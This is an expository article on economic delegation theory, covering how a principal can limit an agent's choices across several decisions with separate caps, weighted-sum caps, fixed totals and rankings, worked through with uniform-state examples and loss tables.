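# Delegating several decisions at once: the shape of the set of permitted actions

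## Delegation of one decision, and what happens when it is repeated for several

In economics, delegation means leaving a decision to someone who knows more about it, within limits fixed in advance. A firm lets a manager choose how much to invest, up to a spending cap. A regulator lets a monopolist set any price below a ceiling, and a trade agreement lets each government choose its own tariff up to a maximum. The party who sets the limits is the principal, and the party who chooses within them is the agent. The two want somewhat different things. The principal cannot pay the agent for restraint or fine him for excess, so she can only control which actions he is allowed to take.

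Most of the theory deals with one decision on one scale, such as a price or a budget. Its main result gives the conditions under which the principal should permit a single unbroken range of actions. Kleiner (2026) notes in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* that economists have used this result to explain spending caps, price ceilings and maximum tariffs. But agents often make several decisions. A manager invests in several projects, and the US Congress leaves many decisions to a single federal agency. The principal must then choose which combinations of actions to permit. She can set a range for each decision separately, applying the one-decision theory to each, or she can let the limit on one decision depend on what the agent does in another.

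### The problem with a single decision

The agent sees a fact, called the state and written s, that the principal does not. It is convenient to measure the state by the agent's ideal action, so in state 0.7 his ideal action is 0.7. The principal's ideal action is always lower by a fixed amount β, called the bias. If β = 0.25, her ideal action in state 0.7 is 0.45. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and that side's ideal action, so a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1. The principal knows β and how likely each state is. In the simplest case, the state is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so all values in the interval are equally likely.

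Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977 and solved this simplest case, according to the history in Ball and Gao (2023), *Benefiting from Bias*. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, kept the uniform state and the squared losses but let the bias change with the state. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, then characterised the best limits for a much wider range of biases and distributions. The ban on payments is realistic in many applications. Economists who first studied the regulation of a monopolist with hidden costs assumed that the regulator could pay the firm, but Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, credit Alonso and Matouschek with observing that the law often forbids such payments. A regulator who cannot pay the firm can only restrict its prices.

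The principal decides which actions the agent may choose from. These actions form the permitted set, which the papers call the delegation set. Under full discretion, the set contains every action. At the other extreme, it contains only one, and the agent's knowledge goes unused.

The principal could instead ask the agent to report the state and then act on the report by a rule she has announced beforehand, which economists call a mechanism. If the rule is deterministic, so that each report leads to one definite action, this achieves nothing that a permitted set cannot. The agent knows the rule and cares about his report only for the action it brings, so he sends the report that leads to the action he likes best. He is therefore choosing from the set of actions the rule can produce. Conversely, any permitted set defines a rule that matches each report with the action an agent in that state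 would pick from the set, so an agent facing this rule has no reason to lie.

In an example from Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, the principal wants the action 1/6 when the state is below 1/3 and 2/3 when it is above. She announces that rule and asks the agent to report the state. If the state is 0.4, an honest report leads to 2/3, which is 0.27 from the agent's ideal, while a report of 0.2 leads to 1/6, which is 0.23 away, so he reports 0.2. He reports a state below 1/3 whenever the true state is between 1/3 and 5/12, because he prefers the nearer action and 5/12 is the midpoint between the two. The outcome is the same as if the principal had let him choose between 1/6 and 2/3 without asking for a report.

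Two qualifications apply. First, a mechanism may assign a lottery, a random draw over actions, to a report, and a plain set of actions cannot reproduce that. Kleiner therefore allows lotteries throughout, and they help in some problems with several decisions. Second, the principal must commit to accepting any permitted action the agent picks. If the agent has full discretion and picks 0.6, she can infer that the state is 0.6 and would now prefer 0.6 − β. If she could overrule him, he would learn to ask for more than he wants, and she could infer less from his choices.

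When there is only one decision, the agent's behaviour under any permitted set is a series of what *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) calls escalators and stairs. On an escalator, the agent takes his ideal action, which rises with the state. On a stair, he takes the same action across a range of states, which economists call pooling. The action doesn't jump where an escalator meets a stair, but where two stairs meet it jumps upward, at the state where the agent is indifferent between the two actions (5/12 in the example above). The principal must decide where to put the escalators and stairs.

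### The optimal cap

Discretion lets the agent use his knowledge but also act on his bias. In the uniform case, full discretion puts the action β above the principal's ideal in every state, so her loss is always β². With no discretion, she fixes the action at her average ideal, 1/2 − β. Her loss is then the squared difference between the state and 1/2, which averages 1/12. Full discretion is therefore better for her than none when β is below about 0.29.

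A cap does better than either for any β between 0 and 1/2. Let c be the cap. In states below c the agent takes his ideal action and the cap makes no difference to him. In states above c he would like to go higher, so he takes c itself, and the cap is said to bind. Moving the cap slightly changes the action only in states where it binds. The principal should therefore choose c as though she already knew that the state lay above it, and the best single action for a group of states, when losses are squared, is her average ideal action over the group. This gives the condition for the optimal cap: it must equal the principal's expected ideal action given that it binds. Ball and Gao give the same condition for general distributions and biases. (They measure the state from the principal's ideal instead of the agent's, so their formulas look slightly different.)

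With a uniform state, the states in which the cap binds run from c to 1 and average (1 + c)/2. The principal's ideal averages (1 + c)/2 − β. Setting this equal to c gives

c = 1 − 2β.

Minimizing the total loss directly gives the same answer. Each state s contributes β² if it is below c and (c + β − s)² if it is above. The derivative of the total with respect to c is (1 − c)(c − 1 + 2β), which is negative when c is below 1 − 2β and positive when c is between 1 − 2β and 1, so the loss falls until c reaches 1 − 2β and then rises.

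For β = 1/4, the cap is 1/2 and binds half the time. When it binds, the state averages 3/4 and the principal's ideal action averages 1/2, the same as the cap. The action is too high for her in states just above 1/2 and too low in states close to 1, and these errors cancel on average. Her loss is β² − 4β³/3, or about 0.042, compared with 0.0625 under full discretion and 0.083 under no discretion.

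This solution has no floor, because a floor would raise the action in low states, where the agent already chooses a higher action than the principal wants.

As the bias grows, the cap falls, and at β = 1/2 it reaches 0, the bottom of the range of states. From there on, the agent wants to exceed the cap in every state, so the condition sets it at the principal's average ideal over all states, which is 1/2 − β. The permitted set has shrunk to one action, which she could have chosen without consulting him. So with a single decision, the agent's knowledge is useless to her once his bias reaches half the range of states, even though he knows the state exactly and she has only a rough idea of it.

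### When an unbroken range is the best set

The derivation gives the best cap, but it does not show that a cap is the best kind of set. The principal might also forbid some actions below the cap. If she removes a gap of width w, an agent whose ideal lies in the gap moves to the nearer edge. With a uniform state, he moves down as often as up, and by the same distances. His average excess over the principal's ideal therefore stays at β, and the gap only makes his action follow the state less closely. This adds w³/12 to her expected loss, so the gap harms her however large the bias is.

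The calculation changes if low states are more likely than high ones. The agent then moves down more often than up, so the gap lowers the average action, and a principal who thinks the actions too high may gain from it. If f is the density of the state (how likely states near a given point are) and f′ is its slope, the added loss from a short gap is close to (f + βf′)w³/12. The gap helps the principal only where f′/f is below −1/β, that is, where the density falls steeply enough given the bias. Ball and Gao assume that the density never falls this steeply, and with a constant bias that is enough to make an interval optimal when the agent knows the state.

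This also helps explain why results for small biases are so general. As β shrinks, so does the term βf′, and a gap stops benefiting the principal under almost any distribution. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) find that for small biases a cap is optimal for any smooth distribution of the state, and their 2008 paper shows that the conditions for an interval to be optimal hold when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

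For larger biases, Kleiner gives a condition that is easy to check. If the bias is constant and the density is log-concave, the best permitted set is a closed interval, possibly a single action. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upward. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all meet this condition. A distribution with two separate humps does not, and a gap in the permitted set may then be worthwhile. Under the same condition, lotteries cannot improve on the interval either, so a principal delegating one decision has little reason to consider anything more elaborate.

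An interval can also fail to be optimal when the agent's bias depends strongly on the state. In the uniform case, the best set may then contain just two actions, a result that Ball and Gao credit to Melumad and Shibano. The original abstract describes the best rule as becoming "discontinuous" when there is enough disagreement. Menus with a few fixed options are fairly common in practice. Amador and colleagues mention hospitals that ask volunteers to pick from set shifts and charities that suggest a handful of donation amounts. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that with finitely many states the best sets have a different structure from Holmström's but approach his solution as the number of states grows.

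Everything so far assumes that the agent already knows the state. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to spend effort to learn it, and in that case a gap in the middle of the permitted set can be useful. An agent who has learned nothing would like to take a safe, average action. Forbidding that action and those near it makes it worse for him to stay uninformed, which gives him a reason to investigate. This matters when applying the interval result to real organisations, where managers and advisers often have to investigate before deciding. Most of the theory of several decisions takes the agent's knowledge as given.

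### The same cap, twice

In Kleiner's running example, the agent makes two decisions instead of one. The state has one component for each decision, s₁ and s₂, which are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The agent's ideal pair of actions is (s₁, s₂), and the principal's is (s₁ − β, s₂ − β). Each side's loss is the squared distance from its ideal, summed over the two decisions.

The two decisions seem unconnected, because the first component of the state carries no information about the second, and a miss in one decision does not make a miss in the other any better or worse. It therefore seems natural to apply the single-decision solution to each and cap each action at 1 − 2β. On a graph with one action on each axis, the permitted pairs then form a box. For β = 1/4, the agent may choose any pair in which neither action exceeds 1/2.

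Since the losses add up, the principal's total loss is twice the loss from one decision. Under full discretion it is 2β². With no discretion it is 1/6, whatever the bias. With the best separate caps it is 2β² − 8β³/3, for β ≤ 1/2.

| Bias β | Cap on each action | Loss, full discretion | Loss, no discretion | Loss, separate caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
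| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.167 | 0.149 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The caps help most at intermediate values of β. At β = 0.25, they cut the loss by a third compared with full discretion and by half compared with no discretion. They barely improve on full discretion at β = 0.10, because the agent's preferences are close to the principal's, or on no discretion at β = 0.40, because the caps bind four-fifths of the time.

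These are the best separate limits, yet they rule out some pairs of actions that both sides would prefer. Kleiner traces this to the cap on a single decision, which is so tight that in high states even the principal would like a higher action. With β = 1/4 and a state of 0.9, her ideal is 0.65, but the cap limits the agent to 0.5. With only one decision she can do no better, because raising the cap would also let the agent choose a higher action in state 0.6, where she wants only 0.35.

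With two decisions, the agent has something to offer in return. Suppose the first decision calls for a high action and the second for a low one, say s₁ = 0.9 and s₂ = 0.3. Under the separate caps, the agent chooses 0.5 and 0.3. The principal prefers 0.65 and 0.05, so the first action is too low for her and the second too high. Her loss is 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.085. The agent gets what he wants in the second decision but falls 0.4 short in the first, for a loss of 0.4² = 0.16.

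Suppose the agent raises the first action by 0.15 and lowers the second by 0.15, ending at 0.65 and 0.15. The first action is then exactly what the principal wants and the second is only 0.1 too high for her, so her loss drops from 0.085 to 0.01. For the agent, the first action is 0.25 too low and the second is 0.15 too low, and his loss drops from 0.16 to 0.085. Both would accept this trade. At this bias, a small enough trade of the same kind benefits both sides whenever exactly one of the two caps binds, which happens half the time. But the pair (0.65, 0.15) lies outside the box, because the limit on the first action stays at 0.5 no matter how much the agent gives up in the second. To permit the trade, the principal would have to make the limit on one action depend on the choice of the other, which economists call linking the decisions.

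## A cap on the weighted sum of the decisions

The simplest way to link several decisions is to set one limit for all of them together. For example, a manager with several projects gets a total budget instead of a ceiling on each project, so he can spend more on one if he spends less on another. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel 2016) extends the cap from one decision to several. When the agent's biases are constant, this cap is a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions, and therefore on their weighted sum, so we can call it a sum cap. The papers call the permitted set a half-space, because with two decisions it covers everything on one side of a straight line.

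In the running example, the principal and the agent disagree only about the total of the two actions. The bias is the same in both decisions, so both want the first action to exceed the second by s₁ − s₂. The principal can therefore limit the total and let the agent divide it, even though her loss depends on each action separately.

### Deriving the limit from the difference in payoffs

The same reasoning works for any problem in which the difference between the two payoffs splits into two parts:

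agent's payoff − principal's payoff = G(a) + h(s).

Here a stands for the whole list of actions and s for the state. The first part, G, depends only on the actions, and the second, h, depends only on the state. The agent cannot change h, so G captures the whole conflict of interest. Suppose the principal permits every combination of actions for which G is at most some number K.

In a state where the principal's ideal actions give G = K, the agent chooses those actions. His payoff equals hers plus G plus a constant. Her ideal actions maximise her payoff, and no permitted combination of actions has a higher G, so they also maximise his payoff among the permitted combinations.

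In other states, K is too high or too low. An agent who comes up against the cap behaves as if he were free to choose any action but maximised his own payoff minus λG, where the Lagrange multiplier λ is just high enough to keep him within the cap. If λ = 0, the cap doesn't bind. If λ = 1, he maximises the principal's payoff, apart from the term h, which he cannot affect. If λ is between 0 and 1, he moves only part of the way towards her ideal, and if it is above 1, he overshoots it. The principal wants a cap for which λ is close to 1 in most states.

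With constant biases and squared losses, the agent's payoff is −Σ(aᵢ − sᵢ)² and the principal's is −Σ(aᵢ − sᵢ + βᵢ)². Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2Σβᵢaᵢ plus terms in the state alone. The factor of 2 makes no difference to the shape, so the cap is

β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β_N a_N ≤ K.

The weight on each action is the agent's bias in that decision. If all the biases are equal, this is a cap on the plain sum. If the agent wants too much of one action and too little of another, the second weight is negative, and the cap limits the difference between the two. A decision in which the agent has no bias has zero weight and drops out of the cap. If the decisions differ in importance, so that both sides multiply the squared miss in decision i by kᵢ, the weight becomes kᵢβᵢ.

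### How the agent responds

With squared losses, the agent chooses the permitted point closest to his ideal. If his ideal lies beyond the cap, that point is on the line (or, with more than two decisions, the plane) that bounds the permitted set. The shortest path there is at right angles to the boundary, which here means reducing each action in proportion to its bias. With biases of 0.3 and 0.1, he reduces the first action three times as much as the second. The principal wants the same three-to-one ratio, so the agent moves in the direction she wants, though he may move too far or not far enough.

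The distance is where λ comes in. The agent's actions are sᵢ − λβᵢ, and the principal's ideal actions are sᵢ − βᵢ. When the cap binds,

λ = (β·s − K)/|β|²,

where β·s is the weighted sum of the agent's ideal actions and |β|² is the sum of the squared biases.

These results depend on using the right weights. Suppose the biases are 0.3 and 0.1 but the principal caps the plain sum. The agent then cuts both actions equally. Even if he cuts each by 0.2, which gives the total she wants, the first action is 0.1 too high for her and the second 0.1 too low, for a loss of 0.02 in every state where this happens. With many decisions, the loss per decision from equal weights is the variance of the biases across decisions, and adding more decisions does not remove it.

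### The cost of a fixed total

A fixed-sum rule is easier to analyse than a cap, because it binds in every state. The principal requires that β·a, the weighted sum of the actions, equal a set number. The best number is the weighted sum she expects to want. The agent then divides the total as she would, and her only loss comes from states in which she would have preferred a different total. This loss averages

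Var(β·s)/|β|².

If the components of the state are independent and each has variance σ², then Var(β·s) is σ²|β|², and the principal's total loss is σ². This loss doesn't depend on the size of the biases or the number of decisions. With uniform states, it is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Under separate caps, by contrast, each new decision adds the same amount to the loss. At β = 1/4, the best separate caps produce the same loss as a fixed total when there are two decisions. With ten decisions, their loss is 0.417, five times the loss from a fixed total.

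The agent cannot raise one action without lowering another, so if all the biases are equal, he divides the total according to the differences between his ideal actions, and the size of the bias has no effect. The principal needs to know the total she expects to want, but not how much more the agent would like. This is one reason *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) also uses budgets to protect a principal who is unsure of the agent's preferences.

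A fixed total can hurt the principal because the agent must use all of it. At β = 1/4, the best total for two decisions is 1/2. If the state is (0.1, 0.1), the agent prefers a total of 0.2, which is already more than the principal wants. The rule makes him raise both actions to 0.25, and her loss rises from 0.125 to 0.32.

### The best sum cap in the running example

A sum cap lets the agent stop below the limit. To choose its level, the principal applies the same condition as for a single decision: the cap should equal the total she expects to want, given that the cap binds. With equal biases and two decisions, she wants a total of s₁ + s₂ − 2β, so

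c = (average of s₁ + s₂ when it exceeds c) − 2β.

With uniform states, s₁ + s₂ lies between 0 and 2, and values near 1 are the most likely. For c up to 1, it falls below c with probability c²/2. Working out the average above c turns the condition into

c − βc² − c³/6 = 1 − 2β.

At β = 1/4, the solution is about 0.653. The cap binds in 79% of states. In the other 21%, the agent takes his ideal actions and the principal loses 2β² = 0.125, which contributes 0.027 to the average. The states where the cap binds contribute another 0.038. Her expected loss is therefore about 0.064, which is 23% less than under the best separate caps.

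In the state (0.9, 0.3), separate caps left both sides wanting to trade. Under the sum cap, the agent's ideal total of 1.2 exceeds the cap by 0.547, so he cuts each action by 0.273 and chooses roughly (0.627, 0.027). The principal's ideal is (0.65, 0.05), so she loses 0.001, compared with 0.085 under separate caps. The agent's loss falls from 0.16 to 0.15.

The sum cap does worse than separate caps of 0.5 when both components are high. In the state (0.9, 0.9), the agent has nothing to trade and must settle for about 0.327 in each decision, although the principal would like 0.65 in each. She loses 0.209, compared with 0.045 under separate caps. In the state (0.6, 0.05), the agent's ideal total of 0.65 is just within the sum cap, so he takes his ideal in both decisions. She then loses 0.125, compared with 0.085 under separate caps. At this bias, the gains in states where the agent can trade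 outweigh these losses.

At smaller biases they don't:

| Bias β | Best sum cap | Loss, sum cap | Loss, fixed total | Loss, separate caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.018 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

At β = 0.10, separate caps are slightly better than the best sum cap. For biases up to 1/6, the best sum cap is 2 − 6β and the principal loses 2β² − 18β⁴. With separate caps she loses 2β² − 8β³/3, which is less whenever β is below 4/27, or about 0.148. When the bias is small, a good limit interferes only in extreme states. The sum cap of 1.4 binds in 18% of states, all with both components fairly high. With separate caps of 0.8, at least one cap binds whenever either component is high, which happens in 36% of states. The sum cap does not bind in a state such as (0.95, 0.2),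 even though the principal knows that 0.95 is close to the top of the range and that the agent cannot want much more in that decision.

At large biases, the advantage reverses. Once β reaches 1/2, the sum cap binds in every state, so the total is fixed. With a single decision, the agent's knowledge became useless to the principal at this point. With two, she still loses only 0.083, half of what she would lose by fixing both actions herself, and her loss stays the same however large the bias becomes. She can no longer learn from him how high the total should be, but he can still tell her which decision needs the higher action.

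### What Frankel proves

The payoff difference is a good reason to try a cap on the weighted sum, but it does not prove that the cap is optimal. When states are uniform and the bias is small, another permitted set in the table does better. According to Kleiner, Frankel proves that the sum cap is exactly optimal when losses are squared, biases are constant, and the components of the state are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

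The normal distribution matters because it looks the same from every direction. On a graph of the two actions, we can draw an arrow in the direction of the agent's biases and measure each action pair by its position along the arrow and its position at right angles to it. Squared distance is the same as with the original axes, and the two sides disagree only about the position along the arrow, where the agent's bias is |β|. If the components of the state are independent normal draws with equal variances, the state's positions in these two new directions are independent normal draws too, so the agent's knowledge of one carries no information about the other.

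The problem therefore splits into one biased decision and one on which both sides agree. Because the normal density is log-concave, the best limit on the biased decision is an interval, here one with only an upper end. A cap on the position along the arrow is a cap on β·a. The principal cannot do better by spoiling the agreed decision to discourage high requests along the arrow. Doing so would lower both sides' payoffs by the same amount, just as adding a lottery would, and lotteries cannot improve on the interval when the density is log-concave. The same argument works with more than two decisions, since there is still only one direction of disagreement.

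Uniform states do not have this property. They fill a square, and the distance from its center to its edge depends on the direction. The parts of the state along the arrow and across it are no longer independent, because if the total is close to 2, both components must be close to 1 and the difference between them must be small. When the states are not normally distributed, whether a sum cap is exactly best depends on the distribution, and other shapes can do better.

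Frankel's other main result does not assume normality. When an agent makes many independent decisions, a cap gives the principal nearly the payoff per decision that she would get if she knew the state herself. By the fixed-sum formula, her total loss stays at σ² as N grows, so her loss per decision, σ²/N, approaches zero. One decision may call for an unusually high action, but high and low values mostly cancel across many independent decisions, so she can predict the total well.

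Under the best fixed total with equal biases, the multiplier λ averages 1 with a standard deviation of σ/(β√N). At β = 1/4 with uniform states, the standard deviation is 0.82 for two decisions, 0.37 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred. The agent is therefore often far from acting on the principal's behalf with two decisions, but usually comes close with a hundred. The difference between a cap and a fixed total also disappears as the number of decisions grows. With ten decisions, the agent's ideal total averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.91, so a cap close to the principal's expected total of 2.5 binds more than 99% of the time.

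This result is less useful for a principal with only a few decisions to delegate. Any method that uses up the predictable part of the total will do well in the limit, so we cannot tell from the limit which method is best when N is 2 or 3, where the choice can matter. Kleiner makes the same point about earlier work by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, who showed in 2007 that linking independent decisions brings a principal close to her ideal payoff as the number of decisions grows.

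### When the decisions are correlated

The results for many decisions rely on independence. If something raises the agent's ideal action in every decision at once, such as a general increase in building costs, the high values no longer cancel against low ones. Suppose that each component of the state has variance σ², that every pair of components has correlation ρ, and that the biases are equal. Then the loss per decision under the best fixed total is

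σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

With ρ = 0, this gives σ²/N as before. With any positive correlation, the loss per decision falls towards ρσ² as N grows, but not below it, because adding decisions cannot average out what they have in common. For example, at ρ = 0.2 with ten decisions and uniform states, a fixed total gives a loss of 0.023 per decision, compared with a lower limit of 0.017.

Correlation does not affect the separate caps, because each depends only on the distribution of its own component. At β = 1/4, the principal's loss under them is 0.042 per decision, half of σ², whatever the correlation. A fixed total gives a smaller loss if the correlation is below 0 with two decisions, below 0.44 with ten, and below 0.5 with very many. With two decisions and ρ = −1, one component rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so the principal knows the total in advance and loses nothing by fixing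 it.

At ρ = 1, all the components are equal, so the agent cannot trade one decision against another. A fixed total then gives the principal a loss of σ² per decision, the same as fixing every action without consulting the agent. The loss is smaller under a sum cap. With two uniform components and β = 1/4, the best sum cap is 1. An agent who wants a higher total takes 0.5 in each decision, as he would under separate caps, so linking the decisions neither helps nor hurts the principal.

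A principal deciding whether to use a sum cap therefore needs to know how much of the variation in the agent's ideal actions is common to all the decisions. The number of decisions alone can mislead her, because a sum cap on twenty projects that all depend on the same interest rate helps her little more than a cap on one project.

### Biases that grow with the state

Some agents exaggerate, so their bias grows with the size of the action the situation calls for instead of staying constant. It is then easier to measure the state by the principal's ideal. Suppose she wants the actions s, measured as departures from some normal level, and the agent wants αs. If α = 1.5, he wants departures 50% larger than hers, in either direction. In Kleiner's example of this kind of bias, each component is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and the principal wants only a fraction of the change that the agent wants.

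The difference in payoffs does not split into G and h straight away, because it contains a term that multiplies the actions by the state. But multiplying an agent's payoff by a positive number does not change what he would choose. If his payoff is divided by α, the mixed term cancels and

G(a) = (1 − 1/α)(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_N²).

When α is above 1, the factor in front is positive, so the cap on G is a ceiling on the sum of squares. With two decisions, the permitted set is a disc around the normal level. An agent whose preferred point is outside the disc moves from it straight towards the centre until he reaches the edge. This keeps his actions in the same proportion to each other, which is the proportion the principal wants, so only the overall size of the response can be wrong.

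When α is below 1, the agent reacts too little, and the factor is negative. The cap on G becomes a floor on the sum of squares, so the agent may choose only pairs outside a disc. He must make a large enough change, but he can choose which decision to change and in which direction. Unlike the set permitted by every sum cap, this set has a hole in the middle, so a mixture of two permitted pairs, such as the average of a large increase and an equally large decrease, may not be permitted.

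With two decisions whose components are uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, the principal loses 0.042 if she gives an agent with α = 1.5 full discretion, and 0.167 if she ignores him and keeps both actions at the normal level. Fixing the sum of squares at its best value, about 0.146, reduces her loss to 0.020. A ceiling is better because it lets the agent respond less when little is needed. The best ceiling on the sum of squares, about 0.208, reduces her loss to 0.009. She also loses 0.042 if she gives full discretion to an agent with α = 0.5. The best floor, again about 0.146, reduces this to 0.020. This agent's own ideal never reaches the floor, so he always ends up exactly on it.

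These limits also differ in the rate at which the agent can trade one action against another. Under a sum cap the rate is constant: with equal biases, one unit less in the first decision always allows one unit more in the second. Under a ceiling on the sum of squares, each further unit of an action uses up more of the allowance than the one before. An agent on the edge of the disc who has made a change of 0.4 in the first decision and 0.1 in the second can give up a small amount of the first and add about four times as much to the second. Frankel points out that a cap can be read as setting how much of one action the agent may have in exchange for another, and discusses this reading for political delegation, capital investment, monopoly pricing and tariffs.

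When biases grow with the state, the payoff difference again suggests a shape but does not prove it optimal. In the abstract, Frankel claims exact optimality only for constant biases. For caps more generally, Frankel claims nearly ideal payoffs when there are many independent decisions. With two decisions and states that fill a square, there is no reason to expect an exact circle to be the best boundary, because a disc is the same in every direction and a square is not.

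## Rankings, fixed totals and quotas when the agent's preferences are unknown

The principal needs to know the agent's biases to set the best sum cap, but often she doesn't. For example, a university that hires a new lecturer to mark exams may not know whether he is strict or lenient, or whether he will bunch the marks together or spread them out. In *Aligned Delegation* (2014), Frankel studies a principal who knows how likely each state is but knows only a set of preferences the agent might have. Each possibility in the set is an agent type. She judges a rule by her expected loss, averaged over states, when she faces the type that is worst for her under that rule.

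Payments would not help her by this standard, even if they were legal. She cannot tell whether she has hired a conscientious teacher, who might ignore a bonus to do right by his students, or an indifferent one, who might care only about the bonus.

Only the agent knows his ideal action, so this section measures the state s by the principal's ideal action instead. The states are still independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and losses are still squared distances.

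### A fixed total for an unknown constant bias

Frankel looks for rules with a property he calls aligned delegation, meaning that every agent type behaves as if he shared the principal's preferences. The only such rule for a single decision is to fix the action in advance, but with several decisions, some of these rules can still use what the agent knows.

Suppose the agent has the same constant bias in every decision, but the principal knows neither its size nor its sign. She can use a fixed-sum rule, since the bias does not affect how the agent divides a total. If the state is (0.9, 0.3) and the actions must add up to 1, the agent chooses 0.8 and 0.2 whatever his bias. Frankel's examples are a teacher who may give any grades that average 3.0 across the class, and a supervisor who may divide a $150,000 bonus pool among employees as he sees fit. Generous and stingy supervisors will divide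 the pool in the same way.

To see why no rule has a better guarantee, take any other rule and an agent with an enormous upward bias. He cares so much about the total that he picks the highest one the rule allows in every state, and he uses his knowledge only to choose among the combinations that reach it. The principal therefore does no better than if she had set that total herself and let someone with her own preferences divide it. Under a fixed-sum rule, she gets exactly that payoff from every type of agent.

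The argument holds only if the agent's bias could be arbitrarily large. A principal who can rule out large biases may prefer to give the agent more freedom. With two decisions, her loss under a fixed total is 0.083 whatever the bias. Her loss under full discretion is 2β², which is smaller if the bias is less than about 0.2 in either direction.

It also helps to know the sign of the bias. If the principal is sure that the agent wants too much, she can replace the fixed total with a cap at the same level. An agent with a large bias still uses the whole allowance, so the principal's guarantee stays the same. An agent with a small bias sometimes chooses a total between the one the principal wants and the cap, which is better for her than the fixed total. Both rules have the same worst case, but she has no reason to choose the fixed total.

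A fixed total can be hard to use in practice because it can call for extreme actions. In Frankel's example, four actions must add up to 2 and the state is (1, 0, 0, 0). Both sides then want to add 0.25 to every action, which makes the first one 1.25. If the scale has a maximum of 1, as marking scales usually have some maximum, the agent has to choose actions that both sides like less.

### Agents who defeat the fixed total

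A teacher who must keep a class average of 3.0 can still give every student a B, or give many A's and many D's. Frankel points out that a fixed total works badly with both kinds of teacher, because they disagree with the school about how far apart students' grades should be, and the rule leaves that choice to them.

We can measure the damage. Suppose that the agent's ideal action is αs plus a constant, so he wants differences between the actions α times as large as the principal does. Under the best fixed total for N decisions, she loses

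(1 + (N − 1)(α − 1)²)/12.

At α = 1, the principal's loss is the usual 1/12. At α = 0, the agent treats all decisions alike, and the principal loses N/12, the same as if she had fixed every action without asking him. She loses more than N/12 if α is above 2. For example, in the state (0.9, 0.3), an agent with α = 3 who must reach a total of 1 would choose 1.4 and −0.4. The principal's loss would be 0.74, compared with 0.20 if she had fixed both actions at 0.5.

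Frankel's remedy for an unknown bias of this kind, which he calls linear, is to fix the sum of squares as well as the sum. The reason is visible in the agent's payoff. Apart from terms he cannot affect, it equals

2αΣaᵢsᵢ + 2bΣaᵢ − Σaᵢ²,

where b is the constant part of his bias. Once the principal has fixed Σaᵢ and Σaᵢ², he can only try to make Σaᵢsᵢ as large as possible. He does this in the same way for every positive α and every b, and so would she. In effect, the teacher receives a mean and a variance for his grades and decides how to meet them.

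With two decisions, only one pair of numbers has a given sum and sum of squares, so the agent chooses only which decision gets the higher number. With more decisions, he has more freedom, which he can misuse if his bias is not linear. Suppose a teacher must give four marks that average zero (measured from some normal level) and whose squares add up to 12. He can give one student 3 and the other three −1 each, or two students about 1.7 and the other two about −1.7. A teacher who likes to single out one star will choose the first pattern even if the class splits evenly into strong and weak students.

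### A ranking with preassigned actions

The principal can protect herself against all of these teachers by choosing the whole list of actions in advance and letting the agent only rank the decisions by their states. The decision with the lowest state gets the lowest action on the list, the next gets the second lowest, and so on. A strict grading curve, with A's for the top 10% and A-minuses for the next 15%, works like this. So does a bonus scheme that pays $50,000 to the best employee in a group and $40,000 to the runner-up.

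An honest ranking requires very little agreement between the two sides. Preferences have increasing differences if moving from a low action to a high one is worth at least as much in a high state as in a low state. Suppose an agent with such preferences has assigned the low action to the high state and the high action to the low state. If he swaps them, he gains at least as much from the move up in the high state as he loses from the move down in the low state. He may want every action to be higher, or lower, or more alike, but he cannot change the list of actions, and he has no reason to misreport within it.

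With squared losses, the best action for each position on the list is the average state of the decision the agent assigns to it. For N independent uniform states, this is j/(N + 1) for the decision ranked j-th from the bottom. For two decisions, the list is 1/3 and 2/3.

Frankel proves that a ranking is worst-case optimal if the set of agent types is wide enough. The set of all types with increasing differences is wide enough, because it includes agents who care first about the average action, then about the spread, then about finer features of the distribution of actions, and only then about the state. Under any rule, such an agent produces practically the same collection of actions in every state and uses his knowledge only to assign them, so the principal might as well pick the collection herself. This holds for any number of decisions and any joint distribution of states, independent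 or not.

The model assumes that the agent applies the same preferences to every decision, which rules out favouritism. A teacher who wants a friend's child to do well will rank that child first, and no fixed list of grades will prevent it. A fixed total doesn't prevent favouritism either. If the agent's bias is 0.3 in one decision and −0.3 in the other, the two cancel in the total and he acts on both in full. The principal then loses 0.263, more than the 0.167 she would lose by deciding everything herself.

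Ranking can also fail when one decision matters more than the other. If it matters twice as much to both sides, an agent who wants high actions may assign the higher action to the important decision even when its state is lower. Frankel fixes this with a lottery over three actions. If the important decision ranks higher, it gets the middle or the high action with equal probability, and the other decision gets the low one. If it ranks lower, it gets the low or the middle action with equal probability, and the other gets the high one. Misreporting then moves the important decision's expected action half as far as the other's, which offsets its double weight. A fixed total needs no lottery here because the principal can weight the sum.

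### What the wider protection costs

A ranking makes an error whenever a state differs from the average for its position. With uniform states, the variance of the j-th lowest of N is j(N + 1 − j)/((N + 1)²(N + 2)). Adding these up over all positions gives a total loss of

N/(6(N + 1)).

| Number of decisions | Loss, no discretion | Loss, ranking | Loss, fixed total with a constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
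| 2 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.152 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 8.333 | 0.165 | 0.083 |

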